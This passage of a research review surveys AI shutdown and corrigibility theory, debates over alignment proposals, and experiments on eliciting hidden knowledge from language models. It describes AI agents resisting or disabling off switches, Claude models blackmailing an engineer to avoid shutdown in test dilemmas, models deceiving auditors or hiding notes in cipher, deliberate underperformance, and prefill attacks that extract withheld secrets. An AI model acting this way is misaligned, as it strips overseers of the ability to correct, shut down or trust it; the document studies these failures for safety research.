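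Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found several limits themselves. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, so the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the chance that the person is wrong. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it useless, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. If the robot can learn about *U* in some other way, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The calculations for imperfect humans also assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls those assumptions typically unrealistic, solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

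### When the programmers have made a mistake

The theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is of the right kind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if the programmers made an error in describing what people might want. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general setting from which the off-switch game comes.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on human preferences that the AI doesn't know. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they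 give. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it.

Carey then tries three repairs. In the first, the programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown commands, so the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This is worth 1 when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. The second repair, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a working AI shut down and achieve nothing. The third, a simple form of utility indifference, succeeds if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the AI and fails if avoiding it is slightly better, for example because the AI can use the button's hardware for something else. The 2015 version has much the same weakness.

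Another repair, from Milli and colleagues, has the AI follow orders for a set period while checking whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the AI obeys from then on. Carey's counterexample is an AI that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. To this AI, the human seems to order the same action every time, so it predicts the orders perfectly, passes the check, and keeps performing the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the human can no longer stop it.

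Carey's examples refute the assumption that the AI's beliefs and reward function are free of serious errors, but not the theorem itself. This matters in practice because people want an off switch in case everything else has gone wrong. Carey asks for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system should have no incentive to remove this module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework, but the paper doesn't construct one.

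### When the human might be wrong or know less

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that deference can fail even if the programmers have made no mistake. Suppose Rob is now more confident and thinks the hotel's value is somewhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Now let *ε* be the probability that Alice's answer is misleading, because of a poor connection, a lie or self-deception. Asking is then worth

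0.9(1 − *ε*) · 45 − 0.1*ε* · 5 = 40.5 − 41*ε*.

If Alice's error rate *ε* is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. Lowering her error rate doesn't restore the guarantee, because Rob would still book without asking if he were confident enough.

Neth also objects that the agent may not want information. The theorem resembles a result by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. That result applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an advanced agent would probably realise that it might update incorrectly.

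One reply is that Rob shouldn't defer if Alice is likely to be mistaken. Neth accepts that Rob may be acting sensibly by its own standards, but points out that this depends on its initial beliefs. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, but specifying the right initial beliefs about this is presumably just as hard. In one of Russell's examples, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough in the plan and slightly doubts people's answers, it may go ahead without asking.

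Neth's argument refutes the guarantee of deference, but Neth says it does not refute the broader idea of teaching AI systems what people want as they go along. An agent of this kind might still defer almost all the time, though Neth sees no good reason to think failures would be extremely rare.

A perfectly rational human isn't enough either if the human and the AI know different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

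| Code the AI has | Value of running it on version 1.0 | Value of running it on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 3 | −1 |
| Modern | −5 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, users with version 1.0 refuse, because running unknown code would be worth −1 to them on average. Users with version 2.0 accept, because it would be worth 2 to them, and the overall average is 1. The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Users can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so those with version 2.0 accept and those with version 1.0 refuse. Legacy code is worth 1 on average under this policy and modern code 2.5, for an overall average of 1.75. A perfectly helpful AI therefore runs code without asking a perfectly rational user half the time.

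This counterexample depends on the AI being unable to say which kind of code it has. If it could, always asking would be worth 2, more than either of the other policies. A builder could therefore answer the counterexample by improving communication, but that wouldn't help an AI with Carey's sign error.

Uncertainty still has a role in later models despite these counterexamples. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human with limited rationality and find that an AI must be uncertain about the human's preferences to leave its off switch alone. The earlier counterexamples show that this uncertainty isn't sufficient. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents treat human override as a disadvantage whatever their goals are, but it accepts the off-switch game as an objection and restricts its thesis to agents that regard their goals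 as settled and see nothing to learn or gain from being corrected.

### Theorems as a list of ways out

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) returned to agents with goals of their own and proved three theorems that cover more of these agents than the 2015 results did. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. By the first theorem, an agent that satisfies six conditions will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses it.

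According to the second theorem, useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five in either a short life or a long one. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more discoveries. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs, so it has one in at least 30.

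The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. But it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 later.

An agent that doesn't try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley looked through them for one that designers could safely give up.

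| What designers could try | Thornley's assessment |
|---|---|
| Train the agent to dislike tampering with the button | Nobody could be confident that the dislike was general enough or strong enough |
| Build an agent that doesn't think even one step ahead | It is hard to see how it could be useful |
| Build an agent that doesn't prefer a higher chance of a better outcome | It wouldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
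| Let preferences depend on the available options, as in utility indifference | Some promise, but the problems found in 2015 remain |
| Make the agent impatient | Promising, but every degree of impatience makes it less useful |
| Give the agent incomplete preferences | Left for later work |

Thornley pursued the last of these. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. But someone who can't choose between becoming a pilot and becoming a lawyer may still be unable to choose if the pilot's salary goes up by $100. This is called a preferential gap, and agents with complete preferences don't have any.

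One proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Given a short life, such an agent prefers discovering five facts to discovering four, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however many facts it discovers in each. When it can choose the length, it chooses at random. Blocking the shutdown button would only make a long life more likely, so the agent won't give up anything to do it.

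An old objection to incomplete preferences is that a trader could exploit the agent through a series of swaps that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free, and the agent might complete its preferences to prevent this. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, and for engineering purposes it doesn't matter whether philosophers would call that rational.

### What neutrality costs

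In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions both the theorems and the proposal. He objects that the first theorem describes what an agent wants when nobody has asked it to shut down. A dog that has picked up something disgusting prefers to eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner says so. Similarly, an agent learns from a shutdown request that carrying on may lead to disaster, and if it has some respect for people's wishes, it will care whether it obeyed. This objection challenges one of the theorem's conditions, that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.

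But the objection assumes that the agent trusts people's signals and cares about their preferences. The off-switch game relies on the same trust, so Carey's and Neth's counterexamples are relevant here too. Thorstad replies that an agent could be far from perfectly aligned and still care enough to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that anyone who disagrees should give an argument. But the agent's respect for people's wishes is one of the things a designer who wants assurance in advance is unsure of.

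Thorstad's objection to the proposal is about its cost. Cullen and colleagues trained agents on small grids where they collect coins and can lengthen the game by pressing a button. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

−Σ*ₗ* P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*),

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent brings about length *l*. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

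However, this measure of usefulness ignores the benefit of a longer game. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects 100. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it collects everything available in whichever game it plays. The loss has no upper limit. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes, whether or not they end up in jail.

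Cullen and colleagues knew that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thorstad's example shows that the proposal only partly meets the requirement that the agent pursue its goals competently when nobody wants it to shut down, but it doesn't show that a neutral agent would resist shutdown. How much this matters depends on how often a task requires the agent to keep itself running, and people could do some of that work for it.

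### Whether the proposals build on one another

Thornley's theorems extend the 2015 results beyond agents that maximise expected utility, and turn a general worry into a list of conditions that designers could try giving up one at a time. Work on the off-switch game has established fairly precisely what deference depends on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know, and adds a shutdown instruction to every action. One of its conditions is that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other.

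Old failures also recur in new settings. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies an agent, the "child", that earns a reward for care while a supervisor, the "mother", can interrupt its other rewards. When the child can switch the mother off, it does so if the reward for care is less than about 82% of its own reward. The paper concludes that the reward for care would have to grow with the child's own reward. Soares and colleagues had found the same problem eleven years earlier with a fixed reward for shutting down, and tried to solve it with utility indifference.

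Later work has mostly dropped the requirement that defeated utility indifference, which was that the agent maintain its shutdown button. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to influence whether it is pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He notes that corrigibility in the 2015 sense also includes repairing the button and passing corrigibility on to new agents, but he leaves those requirements out, as does Thorstad. It is reasonable to solve an easier problem first, but an agent that won't give anything up to lengthen its life won't do so to shorten it either. Unless its preferences between lives of the same length give it a reason to maintain the button, such an agent would let the button decay, as an indifferent agent does.

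## Informal criticism and who decides that a proposal is broken

Few alignment proposals are precise enough for a theorem to refute. Most appear as posts on LessWrong, a site where people debate AI risk, or on its offshoot, the Alignment Forum. A proposal's reputation depends largely on readers' comments. The sites have no referees, and no one formally declares that a proposal has failed.

Yudkowsky did much to set the tone of informal criticism. *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022, lists his reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One is his claim that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to be dangerous if misaligned. A breaker can test almost any plan against a list like this.

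Yudkowsky has also complained that some plans are too vague to criticise properly. An AI that does limited tasks and accepts correction has different problems from one that acts on humanity's values without supervision, and a proposer who hasn't chosen between them may think their plan avoids the problems of both. His 2018 critique of Christiano's approach was very long, partly because it had to follow several branches of the plan, which all looked doomed to him for different reasons.

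### Soares's review of other people's plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, went through more than a dozen approaches, most of them under their researchers' names. He asked much the same question about each: how would it keep an AI aimed at the intended goal through a "sharp left turn", when the AI's capabilities suddenly start to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not?

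The idea comes from an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people never came to want that for its own sake, and they invented birth control once they were clever enough. Most of their later knowledge accumulated in culture rather than in their genes, so selection had little chance to correct them.

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* had described how this might look inside a company. A fictional team trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to follow goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's capabilities improve quickly outside its training, and its alignment fails.

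The table gives Soares's versions of some of the plans, with his replies.

| Plan | Soares's reply |
|---|---|
| Train AI systems to be truthful | Nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI aimed even at making diamonds, and truth is a harder concept than diamond |
| Elicit latent knowledge | The AI may invent concepts that the reporter can't interpret, and a reporter clever enough to keep up needs aligning too |
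| Divide the work among narrow AI services | The services are too weak to matter, or one of them contains the whole alignment problem |
| Find a training method that produces capable, aligned AI, and publish it | This assumes a solution and adds two more steps |
| Train hard on a perfect measure of what people value | Many of the AI's abilities may come from somewhere other than training |
| Get AI developers to cooperate | This would buy time, but somebody still has to solve the technical problem |
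| Find a format for concepts that all minds share | This would solve a big part of the problem if it worked, but it probably won't |

By his rough count, at least nine of about fifteen approaches either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid facing it. He thought four or five might help with it, including about three that MIRI supported, and two more could add a little safety if somebody else solved it.

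Like a breaker's attack on a family, this objection covers nine or more plans at once. But most of Soares's replies describe something a plan leaves out, whereas a counterexample describes a case in which a plan goes wrong. A plan that doesn't address the sharp left turn can still work if no such turn happens. Rohin Shah, whose views Soares had caricatured together with Richard Ngo's, agreed that his approach didn't engage much with the scenario, but said he thought it unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he did expect. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

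Several other researchers replied that Soares had criticised something they weren't proposing. The researcher who mainly wrote the alignment appendix to the paper on truthful AI had never considered truthfulness a plan for solving alignment, and quoted the appendix's prediction that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties. Someone speaking for the ELK project explained that it doesn't rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know. Stuart Armstrong said that having an AI ask people about ambiguous cases, which Soares had taken to be central, was a minor part of the work.

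Soares had warned readers about this. Most of the review consists of dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he showed only a few of them to the people concerned because checking took so long. One commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of paraphrases instead of quotations, since a critic who quotes can at least reason carefully about what someone wrote. Another praised the review as a rare serious attempt to engage with other people's research. Both could be right, but the tally can't be read as a list of refuted proposals because it includes some that nobody had made.

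### Christiano asks for a concrete case

Christiano, who thinks researchers should find and work on the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, wrote the longest reply. He thought Soares was relying on an intuition about the "hard part" of alignment that so far had little contact with reality or formal reasoning.

He wrote that researchers at the Alignment Research Center describe specific ways an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training. It might have a causal model of the world that stays accurate in new places, reason correctly through longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. For each one, they ask whether a proposed alignment method would extend equally far. If it wouldn't, they add the gap to their list of problems.

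Christiano then tried to make Soares's worry specific. Soares had argued that an AI might gain abilities in some way other than gradient descent, and Christiano described four ways this could happen:

- The AI searches internally for hypotheses or policies that work well.
- Patterns of thought compete inside the AI, and those that gain influence come to dominate its behaviour.
- The AI reasons about how to think better.
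- The AI uses new algorithms that bring alignment problems of their own.

He thought some of these were real problems but saw none that would defeat his approach. For example, he argued that an AI that is aligned when it starts to improve its own thinking will want to stay aligned, and will be in much the same position as future humans who have to align their own AI systems. The AI might fail, but he saw no reason to think that staying aligned would be harder than aligning the first system. He asked Soares what the AI would actually be computing when the reporter stopped working.

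Another commenter offered the kind of story he wanted. Suppose developers freeze a language model's parameters and give it goals and somewhere to store text. It writes down hypotheses, tests them, records the results, and uses its notes to design better prompts for itself. The whole system could become much more capable without further training and surpass the frozen model assigned to audit it. It might also write the notes in a cipher. The commenter didn't think this especially likely, but a builder could respond to it, for instance by training the auditor on the notes as well.

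### Whether the hard part is making it concrete

John Wentworth, who proposed the plan to find a shared format for concepts, objected to Christiano's method. In a summary he called uncharitable, he said the method assumes that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem isn't the hard part, and that it will automatically fail if this assumption is wrong. Wentworth said that after looking at several strategies, researchers usually notice similar bottlenecks "coming up again and again". He thought they should then look for a description that covers all these bottlenecks and mostly ignore strategies that don't address them, even before anyone has a full formal account. He compared waiting for a formal account to saying that nobody has any idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a phase 3 trial finishes. He also thought that working only on known difficulties would produce strategies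 that don't address unknown ones, which is the opposite of the security mindset.

Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formal. It is concrete if people can discuss examples of it and explain why those examples defeat particular approaches, or if they can say at which step of a plan it will appear and would change their minds if it didn't. He agreed that researchers should generalise from repeated failures and said he did so every day, but he didn't think the sharp left turn came from such a pattern. He said that existing strategies fail for more basic reasons, such as ontology mismatch, and that nobody had an example of one that got past all the concrete difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

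Christiano illustrated this with an imaginary cryptographer who notices that an attacker sitting between two people can read their messages, and tries to improve how they exchange keys. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that this work addresses only a minor part of the problem. Christiano thought the cryptographer was right, because people who are good at security spend most of their time on specific risks. If the risks have a common cause, it should show up in each of them.

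Wentworth seems to have been largely persuaded, since the next reply was "I basically buy it". In another branch of the thread, he defended his method to Ngo, who had worried that researchers could spend forever trying to formalise a problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth said they would have two chances to find out whether the problem existed, first when they looked for a pattern in the failures and again when they tried to formalise it. Ngo replied that working through examples is also a step towards formalising, and that people get lost in abstractions so easily that they should work through examples much more.

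Christiano has the better case on the narrow historical point. Soares's review mostly faults plans for not addressing the sharp left turn, and doesn't show a pattern of plans that had solved everything else running into it. The argument for the turn rests largely on an analogy with evolution, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, argues that the analogy isn't a great one. A commenter under Soares's post had made the related objection that evolution acted directly only on how people learn and what they find rewarding, not on their goals. The commenter concluded that the way a person's values develop during their life is better evidence about AI training.

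Soares may still be right about the danger. Wentworth's more general point also holds, because an intuition can be a good reason to choose one research problem over another long before anyone can describe a case. But it is a weak reason to list someone else's proposal as a failure, because people who lack the intuition can't check the claim.

### Judging without an experiment or a proof

Deciding whether a proposal is broken is difficult even for judges with agreed rules. The organisers of the ELK prize had a published list of counterexamples and the power to decide, and they still admitted to making many fuzzy judgement calls. On a forum, Soares can consider a plan hopeless while its author thinks the criticism leaves it intact, and both can go on working for years.

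Soares's theory is also hard to test against events. In a footnote to the earlier post, Soares raised the objection that his view was unfalsifiable, and replied that a language model's ability to answer moral questions is little evidence either way. He accepted that people had already seen most of the advance warning he expected, so sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He named things that could change his mind, such as a technical understanding of intelligence, or AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify the thresholds beforehand and only hoped to recognise them. Christiano's test is more useful to a third party, because a critic who names the step at which a plan will fail can turn out to be wrong about it.

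Without such a test, people's judgments tend to depend on reputation and self-interest. One commenter on Soares's post thought the field had made very little progress and was creating a class of experts who had to believe in their own research because their salaries and standing depended on it. Such experts would be slow to accept that anyone had broken their proposals.

Criticism can also discourage people from proposing anything. A LessWrong commenter wrote that when a very well respected figure publishes a long, angry post about how useless everyone else's attempts are, most readers conclude that they can't think correctly about such things and should keep quiet, even if they believe they have a solution. According to the commenter, only a few established people, such as Christiano, keep going. If this is right, the public record of broken proposals leaves out ideas that people were too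 discouraged to post, and nobody knows whether those would have failed too.

Others think people learn by proposing and breaking plans in public. Before criticising OpenAI's plan, *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* (2023) thanks the company's alignment team for publishing it, on the grounds that open discussion helps everyone find flaws in their own plans. A commenter under Soares's post would rather specify a doomed model than stay vague, because parts of it might be reusable.

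Some exercises ask newcomers to critique proposals themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares once challenged readers to write down their thoughts on OpenAI's plan before the two published their own. AI-Plans.com held a "Critique-a-thon" in September 2023, and its announcement links to *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. These exercises probably give better feedback when a newcomer can see the flaw once somebody points it out. When experienced researchers disagree about whether there is a flaw, a newcomer mostly learns which of them to believe.

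### AI systems as proposers and critics

OpenAI planned to train AI systems to help with alignment research, so AI might eventually play both builder and breaker. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats evaluation as one of the main obstacles. People can check some research by whether a score goes up, and some by ordinary experiments. Carlsmith expects conceptual research, which has neither check, to be the hardest to evaluate, and the builder-breaker game is almost entirely conceptual.

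People can judge a mathematical proof, even one written by an AI, by checking whether each step follows. They have no comparable way to check whether a story about a future AI is plausible. The dispute under Soares's post suggests that people struggle without one. Specialists who had known each other's work for years disagreed about whether a plan had failed, and sometimes even about what the plan was.

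This is a problem for anyone who wants to use human verdicts to train an AI to judge alignment proposals. Like the human simulator, the AI judge could score well by predicting which arguments people find convincing, and it would then reproduce any blind spots they share.

An AI breaker looks more promising than an AI judge, because people can check a specific failure story for contradictions without trusting the AI that wrote it. But under Christiano's rule, a story counts against a proposal until someone refutes it, and an AI could write thousands of them. People would then need either a much stricter standard of plausibility or another AI to sort the stories, and they would have to trust that AI's judgment.

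If a breaker reported no flaws, that would be harder to interpret. Carlsmith also considers AI systems that deliberately sabotage alignment research, and such a breaker could leave out a flaw it would later exploit. Researchers could check for this by planting known flaws in proposals and counting how many the breaker reports. That would measure its ability and honesty on flaws people already understand, but a breaker that recognised which flaws were planted could report them all and still withhold a new one.

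## Whether the counterexamples on paper occur in trained models

The human simulator is a reporter that training *could* produce. Turner complained that people tend to treat such possibilities as predictions. Experiments can show how often training actually produces such a reporter. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether they can recover the truth from a language model's internals when its output is false.

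### Searching for truth by its consistency

A statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this fact to look for a model's knowledge without any correct answers to learn from. They turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for both. Then they train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and outputs a probability *p* that the statement is true. For *n* questions, with *x*⁺ the "yes" statement and *x*⁻ the "no" statement, training minimises

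(1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* { [*p*(*xᵢ*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*xᵢ*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*xᵢ*⁺), *p*(*xᵢ*⁻))² }.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertainty. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tried this method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. They also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to make the models give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on that model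 rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

So the probe wasn't just copying the model's output. But people know whether cats are mammals, and a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answer to questions like that, so the experiment couldn't show which of the two the probe resembled.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can have zero loss without reporting the truth. For any yes-or-no feature *h* of a question *q*, a probe can output *h*(*q*) for the "yes" statement and 1 − *h*(*q*) for the "no" statement. The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. If *h*(*q*) is what a person would believe, the probe is a human simulator.

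Like the breaker's argument, this shows only that a bad solution exists. A simple probe might be unable to express that solution, so Farquhar and colleagues checked what probes learn. They took movie reviews that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time.

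In a second test, the text described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, the text described only Alice's general position, so her answer had to be inferred. On the questions where her position mattered, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values.

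This is the closest these experiments come to a human simulator, since the probe detects what a particular person thinks. The researchers designed the text to make Alice prominent, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen by accident, but it makes the breaker's story much less far-fetched. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weak assumption to how CCS prepares its data. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, the "yes" or "no" at the end, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have similar problems, because a model that represents its own knowledge may also represent people's knowledge.

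### From easy questions to hard ones

The baseline strategy for the SmartVault is to train a reporter on easy questions in the hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested almost exactly this. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the question and make a systematic mistake when "Bob" does. On addition problems with "Bob", for instance, the models accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

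Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe could learn to predict either the correct answer or what the model is about to output, because the two are the same for Alice. The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

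| Probe | Score on the hardest questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's wrong answers | 0.53 |
| Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts | 0.87 |

The best method recovered 75% of the gap between the bottom and top rows, and 89% when the questions didn't also get harder. This is evidence for the builder, since the probes could have followed the output and mostly didn't. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the output. This difference between layers fits Turner's suggestion that researchers ask which conditions make a failure more or less likely.

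CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Its supposed advantage is that it can train on hard questions too, because it doesn't need answers.

The bad reporter in this experiment followed only a crude rule, since Bob's mistakes come from shortcuts like looking for the word "not". A model of a person's whole understanding of the world would be a much stronger competitor. The fine-tuning was also light, and the models had probably already learned the right answers.

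Slightly earlier, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. It introduced four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something good happened, and in some cases all of them are wrong. One is a Python version of the SmartVault. A program starts with a diamond in a list, and a "robber" and a "protector" each run code. Three checks test the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". The robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault print "Diamond" whatever it contains.

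Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where some good-looking results are fake and the detection method isn't told which. Each version of the diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fakes. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond datasets but did worse than a probe trained on the true answers. On a dataset about whether short programs are correct, none of the techniques closed much of the gap between the baselines and the probe, though the models were also bad at predicting the measurements.

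The third dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to make a certain profit and sometimes plans to fool the auditor. Some of the probes trained on trusted, easy stories scored well below 0.5 on the hard ones, so they tended to rate faked successes above real ones. They had learned to detect something that accompanied success in the easy stories but deception in the hard ones. This doesn't show that the probes were simulating a person. A technique that looked for signs of tampering did better. It was trained on stories in which the measurements disagreed, so it can only be used if some tampering fails visibly.

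### Secrets a model has learned to keep

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor can extract a fact that a model uses but denies knowing. They trained three families of models to keep secrets. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows instructions written in a simple code and refuses to reveal them. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but denies knowing anything about the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, is told what sort of secret to look for and tries to guess it from the trained model's responses, with help from various techniques.

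The most effective techniques needed no access to the network's internals. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. A variant has the model write the user's next message, in case it learned to keep the secret only in its own turns. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. They did much worse on the secret word because training had suppressed that English word. They did notably better when the auditor asked for it in another language.

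Tools that read the network's internals usually helped too, though less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then there may be little for the tools to find. In an earlier draft, the tools had looked unrealistically good on the secret-word model. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to the small, narrow training sets, which had left obvious traces in the activations. They mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation to remove these traces. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer tool that more reliably picks out the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

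Further training can also bring out hidden abilities. According to a December 2025 result listed in *All Publications* by FAR.AI, a research organisation, training reliably restores full performance in models that underperform on purpose. But training also improves models that don't underperform on purpose, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability.

None of this tests the human simulator directly. A secret-keeping model can already express its secret in English, so the auditor only has to get past its refusal. With a human simulator, the honest answer may never have been put into words. If someone started the simulator's answer with "What really happened to the diamond is", the simulator would presumably continue with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The knowledge would still be in the predictor, possibly in concepts that have no simple translation.

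Some newer methods look more like ELK reporters. Activation Oracles, a December 2025 project listed in RSS Parrot's copy of an Anthropic research feed, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, trains language models to answer questions about their own activations. The Continuity Project's *By Construction* describes Introspection Adapters, add-ons that get a fine-tuned model to state what its fine-tuning taught it. If people supply the training answers for such a reporter, the counterexample from the first round still applies, because the reporter could learn to give the answers that people would have supplied.

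### How far alignment training carries over

A model that behaves well throughout alignment training may likewise have learned either the intended principle or something much narrower. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think the models did this mainly because nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for a model acting on its own with software tools.

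Their first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
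| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) In the last row's data, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These data are the least like the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much look-alike data. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on look-alikes improved the test score but not the audit result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on look-alikes, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

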